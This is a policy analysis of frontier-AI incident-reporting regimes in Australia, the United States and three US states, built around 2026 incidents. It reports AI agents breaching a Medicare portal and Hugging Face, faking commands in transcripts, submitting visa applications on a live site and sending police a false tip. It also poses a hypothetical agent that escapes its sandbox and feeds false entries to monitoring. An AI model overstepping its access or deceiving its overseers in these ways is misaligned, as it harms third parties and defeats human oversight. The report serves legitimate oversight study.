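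A prosecution would still have been difficult. The main Commonwealth offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to have intended the access and known it was unauthorised. An AI agent isn't a person in law, and the people at OpenAI who set the research task apparently didn't intend the break-in or know about it. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, seems to have had this problem in mind when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

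### The plan of 10 November

On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate for frontier AI and published 18 recommendations from the rapid review. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties for any frontier AI company that wishes to operate in Australia. The company would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
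- identify and manage serious risks from its models;
- allow independent evaluation of those models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the independent assessments. A company that refused an assessment could face a penalty for doing so, unlike one that refused the British or American institute.

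None of this was law when the government announced it. Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the government was still writing the bills that would create the regulator. The next table separates the commitments from the undecided details.

| Part of the plan | What the government has said | What it has not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All frontier AI companies operating in Australia | The thresholds for companies and models |
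| Incident reporting | Mandatory and rapid | The deadline and the events that trigger a report |
| Model assessment | Mandatory, with the AI Safety Institute as assessor | How much access the assessors would have |
| Penalties | "Significant" | The amounts |
| Criminal liability | Departments will consider options | Whether any new offence will follow |

How Parliament defines the law's scope could decide whether it covers another incident like the one in June. The agent in that incident ran on a model OpenAI had not released anywhere, and the announcement describes frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge. If Parliament applies the duties to models on sale in Australia, research models could fall outside them. If it applies them to the company, a developer with Australian customers would have to report on everything it runs, including agents it tests or trains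 in another country.

The deadline is just as uncertain. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that companies will have to report "immediately" when their models go rogue, whereas the government said "rapidly". HeadTopics reports that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would specify how a company must notify the government. A designated contact point would be a simple improvement, since part of September's delay occurred after OpenAI had sent its message.

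### What the recommendations say about information

The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but some are worded so that accepting them commits it to very little. Under Recommendation 3, the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, so it has agreed only to consider the idea. Ministers made a firmer promise of mandatory notification in their announcement the same day. Because the recommendation covers misaligned behaviour, reporting could include control incidents that harm nobody.

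Recommendation 4 is that the government explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, including protections similar to Australia's "limited use" rules. Under those rules, a company can tell the national cyber agencies about an attack without giving regulators evidence to use against the company. The rules protect the information in the report but do not give the company immunity for the incident.

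Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence has since proposed a similar protection for compulsory reports. Its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, was out by 25 November, when Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* collected the industry's reactions. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators could not use a company's mandatory report of possible unauthorised activity to penalise it. They could still investigate independently and penalise the company based on what they found.

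If OpenAI had reported the breach in August under such a rule, the regulator would have known about it within days but would have needed other evidence before it could impose a fine. The portal's logs might have shown the intrusion, but not what instructions OpenAI had given the agent, what OpenAI's monitoring had picked up in June, or why staff took weeks to send an email. To learn that, the regulator would need the power to issue information notices and preferably to interview staff. None of the six duties requires a developer to answer a regulator's questions or hand over specified documents. The bill may well add such a duty, as laws that create regulators usually do. Without it, the regulator could know about a failure but be unable to prove it, because the limited-use rule restricts how it can use the developer's report.

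The committee's 46 recommendations also include a scheme of embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a lab's systems and activities, the phrase Altman had used for his voluntary offer in September. The committee wants clear reporting deadlines, independent audits and more money for the AI Safety Institute. Labs that train their models abroad, which currently include OpenAI and Anthropic, could satisfy the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, so they would not have to repeat the same tests in every country. But if Australia relied on the British and American institutes, the terms of those institutes' voluntary agreements could limit what its regulator learned.

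### Criminal liability

Under Recommendation 8, the Attorney-General's Department would work with the federal police, Home Affairs and other agencies to consider two changes to the criminal law. One would punish "egregious regulatory non-compliance". If Parliament applied that change to the new reporting duty, a company that deliberately concealed an incident could face prosecution as well as a fine.

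The other is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the break-in, a requirement that was the obstacle in the Medicare case. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes the offence as a world first for AI. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company whose employee or agent pays a bribe for its benefit is guilty unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

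Who bears that burden of proof would greatly affect how much the authorities could learn. If an AI company had to prove that it took reasonable steps, it would have to produce its own risk assessments, safeguard tests and monitoring records, or risk conviction. If the prosecution had to prove that the company did not take those steps, investigators would first have to obtain the records, many of them from abroad. The wording of recommendation 8 allows either approach.

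OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the June breach, according to the Guardian's Bot Mutiny. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether the incident would have broken the proposed laws.

### Objections to the plan

Before the incident, the government had committed itself in its National AI Plan to regulating AI through existing laws. The Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, had argued for the same approach in *Harnessing data and digital technology*, with technology-specific rules only as a last resort, because it feared that poorly designed regulation would stifle the adoption and development of AI. The Medicare incident weakens that position, at least for incident reporting, because the existing notices were each designed for a different kind of harm. It is a much weaker argument for broader AI rules, since a narrow law requiring developers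 to report incidents and answer questions about them would have dealt with most of what went wrong in September.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, is more worried about staffing. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked where the plan accounted for the people who would test models and investigate incidents, and how anyone would know they could do the job. A new Australian team might have to review as much material as METR did after the Hugging Face attack.

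Walsh thinks fines will not work because the companies are too rich, and he wants their executives to be criminally liable. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* argues, by contrast, that threatening executives with prison could discourage companies from building data centres in Australia. It also expects the criminal reforms to be slow, if they happen at all, because several agencies must first agree on them. The companies' need for investment approvals also gives the government some leverage. In late September, OpenAI's Sydney project was still waiting for approval from New South Wales, and Anthropic's planned data centre in Queensland needed clearance from the state and from the Foreign Investment Review Board. Companies awaiting approval have a reason to answer questions even when no law requires it, though perhaps only until the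 approvals arrive.

The government has published the review's recommendations but not the review itself, which makes the plan harder to judge. Albanese suggested that it was withheld for national security reasons. Marles says the review makes clear that Australia already has "really good cybersecurity protections", while HeadTopics refers to findings that security at the agency holding the records fell short of current best practice. Without the review, people outside government can't check either account.

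Parliament may also act slowly. An earlier Senate committee's *Final report* (2024) recommended dedicated legislation for high-risk uses of AI, including general-purpose models. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, about seventeen months later. The Medicare breach has added urgency, but the new bill must also withstand pressure from Washington, which has already attacked Australia's online safety plans as censorship. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, doubts that this pressure will stop the government. He told Reuters that the government either does not expect a backlash or has decided to act anyway because of public concern at home.

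## United States federal reporting orders, 2023 to 2026

The United States had a reporting duty like the one Australia is now designing, but it lasted about a year. President Biden created it by executive order, relying on a statute from the Korean War, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In October 2026, after one of Anthropic's models submitted visa applications on a live government website, Trump's officials announced that reporting such incidents was "not optional", but did not say which law required it.

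### Biden's order and the Defense Production Act

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for that authority. Congress had passed the Act to let the government steer industry towards military needs. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department had long used this power to conduct mandatory surveys of manufacturers.

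The order gave the department 90 days to start collecting reports from any company that was developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This was roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security, for example by making it easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. Each company had to report:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training from intruders;
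- who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, without which nobody can run the model) and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done about them.

Officials could not know in advance which models would be dangerous, so the order set interim thresholds based on computing power.

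| What a company had to report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data centre | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with network links above 100 gigabits per second |

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens of training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. No publicly known model had crossed it when Biden signed the order. A cluster at the third threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in a million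 seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs are much less efficient, but the government could still have learned from a report about a new cluster, before training began, that a company was able to train such a model.

Computing power is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is, but it is useful for a reporting law because a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

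### The proposal for quarterly reports

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report, and in September the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system. Each quarter, a company would have notified the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that it had carried out or planned for the next six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to qualify.

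The proposal therefore combined a standing reporting duty with something close to an information notice. The bureau could also have asked about a model's safety and reliability, or about any risk to national security. Those topics were probably broad enough to cover an attack by a company's own agents. But because the reports were quarterly, the bureau might not have learned of the July attack on Hugging Face until mid-October, when that quarter's report would have been due.

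A person who wilfully fails to provide information under section 705 can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, but an executive would take the possibility of prison seriously. The Act sets the same maximum penalty for an official who wilfully discloses information that a company gave in confidence, unless the President has decided that secrecy would harm the national defence. This protection would have given developers less reason to withhold details of training as trade secrets than they have with voluntary testers.

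Republican lawmakers and free-market groups objected that Congress had never intended the Act for this purpose. Its surveys had mostly measured an industry's capacity at a single point in time, such as how many plants could make a certain component, whereas the order set up continuing supervision. The requirement to report red-team results was the hardest to defend, because whether a chatbot will help a terrorist has little to do with whether industry can supply the armed forces. Critics also cited the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance.

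The Commerce Department argued that the armed forces would come to depend on these models, so the government had to know whether they were reliable and secure. Section 705 is broadly worded, and the order was easier to defend than a licensing scheme because it left companies free to train and release what they liked. No court had ruled on the argument when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as his party's platform had promised. The department had not finalised its rule, so quarterly reporting never began. The revocation did not change the statute, and a later president could use section 705 again as long as Congress keeps it in force.

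### The White House accord

Trump's own early measures relied on cooperation. In June 2026 he signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days for the voluntary review and that the final order cut this to 30. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also provides for officials to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and patch software flaws. This work could help the government learn about weak software, but it does not create a system for reporting what a developer's agents have done.

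On 29 September, after the summer's incidents, Trump signed the White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

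The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each was to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety. Each would also announce how it would stop models from entering "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and would "aim" for a board committee to review compliance by the same date.

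These steps should produce audit findings and committee papers, the kind of internal safety records a regulator would want. But none of the milestones requires a company to send those records to the government or to report an incident.

### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

In 2026 Anthropic was testing a model on filling in a practice copy of a government form. According to Hoefer, the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications for non-immigrant visas, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police criticised Anthropic for taking roughly two months to detect the tip and tell them.

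Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. It contacted the State Department on 8 October and the Super Intelligence Force the next day. Trump had created the force on 4 October. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that he had met the leaders of the largest AI companies shortly before. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael. The force's name reflects a September executive order that, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in certain official documents.

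The force responded on 9 October by telling all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm, and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. Its leaders wrote that this "notification and remediation process is not optional" and called it "a critical national security obligation." *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the statement in full. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the statement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers.

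Anthropic published its own account later that day, confirming several incidents but not identifying the affected systems. The public learned which systems were affected from a State Department official and the Philadelphia police, although the police had just demanded "immediate and full transparency".

### Whether the directive binds anyone

The statement cites no statute or regulation. It refers to the government's responsibility to protect its systems and to a "memorandum of understanding with America's frontier SI labs", which is presumably the accord. A voluntary accord cannot provide the missing legal authority, and it could not bind companies that did not sign it, such as Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI but is not one of the six signatories.

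The President's advisers also cannot create a reporting duty by announcing it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, although he too had cited national security, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. An agency with the right statutory authority could impose a reporting duty, but it would normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments first, as the Commerce Department began to do in 2024. The force did not publish a proposed rule, consider comments or invoke the Defense Production Act.

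The statement also names no penalty. The force warned that delays and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated" but, as Curi and colleagues noted, did not explain how it would enforce this. It set no deadline apart from "immediately", and did not say whether that means immediately after an incident happens or after the company notices it. For the visa application in May, those two dates were more than four months apart.

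Clayton's later remarks suggest that he did not think the duty already applied. On 17 October he cited the visa applications as an example of why the force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). The force had held its first formal meeting two days earlier, and the White House said that no new laws or rules were discussed there, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan (2026). On this evidence the directive was a forceful but voluntary request, and a company that ignored it would not have broken any federal reporting law.

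A company might still find it unwise to ignore. Michael's department buys AI systems, and the government could put a reporting clause in its contracts without new legislation. Ferguson's agency was already investigating several developers. A false report is riskier than no report. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the agency had no power to demand the statement. Failing to report is generally not a crime unless another law requires disclosure. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to report little and to check everything it does report.

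### Building a reporting process

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at the October meeting. It put Michael in charge of a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took on a working group for the accord. The task force also asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

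The next day the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident". It covers incidents that occur while a company trains or tests AI agents. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (National Law Review, 2026) groups the guidance's ten practices under five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

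Much of the advice concerns containment. A developer should give agents the least access they need, use each computing environment only once, and send network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations. It should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in this setup, and should have a quick way to stop the agents. It should resume a run only when its leadership is satisfied with the precautions. OpenAI's responders had allowed an ExploitGym run to continue after the alert of 27 June.

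The advice on records matters more to a regulator. The agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that an agent can't alter unnoticed, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and write an after-action report. METR had to investigate the Hugging Face attack using transcripts that gave no times for individual actions and sometimes showed faked commands. An investigator at a company that followed these practices would have much better evidence. But the practices are voluntary, so a developer can keep poor logs without breaking any rule.

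The agencies' definition of a control incident includes implicit controls as well as explicit ones, so it probably covers the visa applications. The test plainly implied that the model should stay in the practice environment, although Anthropic could argue that the model did what it had been told and merely used the wrong copy of the form. The agencies also mention agents that move machinery in unauthorised ways, contact outsiders or make payments.

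If a hacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. Such an attack would not count as the primary cause of a control incident, though it could still be a cybersecurity incident. This rule separates a model that misbehaves on its own from one that somebody has manipulated. A company may need days of analysis to tell the two apart, so a reporting system that depended on the distinction could delay the first warning. Michael's process is apparently meant to accept reports of both.

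The document also gives companies channels for reporting both control incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Hoefer expects the collected reports to show which controls fail repeatedly and which safeguards catch the failures. The reports can show this only if companies submit enough of them, including the embarrassing ones.

### Limiting liability for companies that report

By November, a month after threatening developers with unspecified consequences, the force was considering incentives. It met on 12 November, and an unnamed official told Bloomberg that agencies had been urged to limit liability for cyber incidents over the next 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays the Bloomberg report, officials thought the criteria agencies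 use to decide whether to act on a cyber incident might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

According to an administration spokesperson's statement reported in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the task force discussed ways for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. On AI developers, the statement mentioned only Michael's progress towards national standards for reporting safety incidents.

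The two accounts may describe different parts of one discussion, but the difference matters. An energy company that reports an attack is usually the victim, and governments often treat victims leniently to encourage reporting. A developer that reports its own agent is responsible for the system that caused the harm, so the same protection would be much harder to justify, particularly to the people whose systems the agent entered.

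The administration does not appear to have published the guidance, so it is unclear whether agencies may still penalise a company using evidence they find independently, as they could under the Australian committee's proposal, or must overlook the incident. It is also unclear whether a company loses the protection by reporting late, or by ignoring earlier warnings as OpenAI's critics say it did.

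Even generous guidance could offer only limited protection. A federal agency can decide not to bring a case, but it can't stop a victim from suing or a state from enforcing its own laws. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, for example, would remain in force. The 12-month period is also short compared with the five years the government generally has to seek a civil fine. Unless protection is permanent for incidents reported during that period, a company could report an incident and face an enforcement case over it two years later.

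Congress can give firmer guarantees. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor their networks for threats and share what they find, but CNA reported in November that the act would expire in December. Congress wrote the act for threats to computer systems, so a developer could not safely assume that it protects sharing a full account of its own agent's misconduct.

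### Enforcement under existing law

While the Super Intelligence Force discussed leniency, the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. The task force, announced on 5 November, is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the founding memorandum, dated 13 October. Under the memorandum, other prosecutors should, at the task force's request, notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle.

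The memorandum creates no new offence, but prosecutors already have compulsory powers that the Super Intelligence Force lacks. A grand jury can subpoena documents and summon witnesses to testify under oath. But it investigates suspected crimes, so it cannot serve as a general system for learning about safety failures. The memorandum's stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. These might not include a developer whose agent escaped through carelessness.

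On 3 December the department announced guidance for prosecutors on judging a company's AI compliance programme. STL.News reports that the guidance emphasises limits on what systems may do without human approval, continuous monitoring, and independent testing. Prosecutors already consider compliance when deciding whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle. A developer under investigation would therefore have a reason to volunteer its safeguard tests and monitoring records, though it would naturally start with the favourable ones.

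### Bills in Congress and the force's recommendations

Congress has not enacted an incident-reporting duty for frontier developers. In September 2024 the House science committee approved a bill directing NIST to develop a voluntary process for tracking AI incidents, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. A much stronger bill, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. A company that released a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

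A more recent bill, whose text Senator Warner's office (2026) published in July, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for testing of frontier models before public release. The government would learn about a finished model's abilities from such testing, but less about incidents that occur during training or involve research models a company never intends to release. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and the binding duties developers faced came from the states.

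The closest federal model is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It requires companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can ask for information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can take the company to court. The Act also protects companies that report by restricting the use of their reports in lawsuits and enforcement.

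The duty cannot take effect until CISA issues a final rule. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported that the agency had postponed the rule to May 2026, four years after the Act passed. The duty falls on the organisation that suffers an incident. Hugging Face might have had to report the July attack under such a law, but it could not have explained what OpenAI's agents were doing. To require that explanation, Congress would have to place a similar duty on the developer.

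The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to send its recommendations to Trump. The deadline is about 1 February 2027 if the period began when Trump created the force, or 12 February if, as Stan reports, it began when the force adopted its charter. Clayton has said mandatory reporting is under consideration. If the force recommends it, Trump could ask Congress for a statute, which might take years. He could act faster under the Defense Production Act, but his administration would have to defend the reading of section 705 that Republicans attacked when Biden relied on it.

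## State reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed incident-reporting laws for frontier developers. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later. The three laws share most of their wording. Each requires developers to file certain documents, but none gives officials a general power to order a company to hand over its records. State attorneys general have that power under older consumer protection laws, and they have started to use it on AI companies.

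### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers any "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's order used the same threshold, but California also counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models had passed the computing threshold when Illinois adopted it in 2026, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

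The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

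A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, and follow it. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

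Other information goes confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. The state could learn from these summaries about models that the company has not released, but it does not receive the full assessments.

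All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
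- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and rival companies cannot use the act to obtain them. The legislature's stated reason was that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The state may still share incident reports with the federal government or other state agencies.

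The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

SB 53 also gives the state a way to get information from insiders. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so it might give little help to the two researchers who believe OpenAI dismissed them over their communications with evaluators.

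### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The original text allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The March 2026 amendments to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cut both maximums by 90% and adopted most of California's definitions.

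New York mainly adds a registration requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Every company must also name three contacts to receive official inquiries, although the Act does not require them to answer. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that fails to file, and it will publish a list of companies that have filed.

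The Illinois House voted 110–0 for a similar bill, SB 315, and the Senate 52–5 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A draft of California's SB 53 described by the California State Assembly would have required audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law dropped the requirement.

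| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that it occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
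| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First anonymised summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

An Illinois auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read this material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor must report any material departure from the law, explain it, and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

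The audit does not cover incident reporting, because it is limited to the section of the Act on frameworks, publications and internal-use summaries. An auditor would probably look at how a company handles incidents, since the company's framework must cover that, but does not have to decide whether the company reported them on time.

Developers may also struggle to find auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or sufficient independence. The Act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but does not define "financial interest". If a joint business group counts as one, Anthropic could not use Accenture, its embedded evaluator, for the Illinois audit.

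### When an agent leaves its test environment

By March 2027, all three states' incident-reporting duties will be in force. Suppose at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, a developer's staff discover that an agent has left its sandbox, reached the internet and copied files from another company's server. The agent ran on an unreleased model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody was injured, and the damage is far below $1 billion.

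If an AI agent escaped by exploiting an ordinary software flaw, California, New York and Illinois would probably not require a report. Their laws cover unreleased models, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack would presumably count only if it caused catastrophic harm. The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 would treat the same escape as a control incident.

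If the agent also sent false entries to the company's monitoring tool to hide its actions, the developer might have to report this, because the fourth category does not require an injury. The developer would first have to decide whether the test was designed to elicit such deception, which a test of hacking ability probably is not, and then whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", which none of the laws explains how to measure. If staff recognised at once that the incident qualified, the reports would be due in New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March and in California by 16 March. If they did not discover the false entries until 10 March, the deadlines would be 13 March in New York and Illinois and 25 March in California.

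New York's Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A company that built and tested an unreleased model elsewhere could argue that it did not have to report to New York, though the argument would be weaker if the model had broken into a server in the state.

The report could be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to attach logs, transcripts or the instructions it gave the agent, or mention earlier warnings. It may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

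The Hugging Face attack happened while California's law was in force. OpenAI's strongest reason to report it would have been that agents had faked some of their recorded actions in transcripts. But METR described the cases it found as small tests that were easy to spot, so OpenAI could have argued that they did not show a greater catastrophic risk. If OpenAI did file a report, the public has no right to see it.

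### Who can demand more

California's SB 53 requires filings but does not empower the Office of Emergency Services to request the underlying documents. Illinois officials can request the audit report, but the company may redact it first. The Illinois Act exempts any unredacted copy officials hold from public disclosure, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some by other means.

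New York's office can go further by making rules. The RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It could then require a root-cause report or a timeline, which would correct the main weakness of the short initial notice. But a rule would apply to every developer, so it could not easily be tailored to one company's missing logs.

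Attorneys general can also use powers from other laws to investigate suspected violations of these Acts. California's Government Code, for example, lets the heads of state departments subpoena records on matters within their jurisdiction. An attorney general who suspected that a developer had hidden an incident could probably use this power to obtain the underlying evidence, but it would be difficult to know that there was something to investigate.

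### Demands under consumer law

Every state prohibits deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can usually demand documents or testimony before deciding whether to sue. The attorney general needs to suspect that a company has misled consumers, but does not need to show that a model is dangerous. If a developer advertises that it tests its models thoroughly, the attorney general can ask to see the tests.

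Texas was among the first to use this power on AI companies. In August 2025 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI because he suspected them of misleadingly marketing chatbots as mental health tools. A year later Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI for records of the Hugging Face attack and of the safety measures in force, which are much closer to the subject of the frontier laws. OpenAI would have had to disclose far less in a report under SB 53.

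Attorneys general often start with a letter. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce delusions. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the attorneys general cited at least six deaths and called for stronger safeguards and testing. The letter did not legally require the companies to produce anything.

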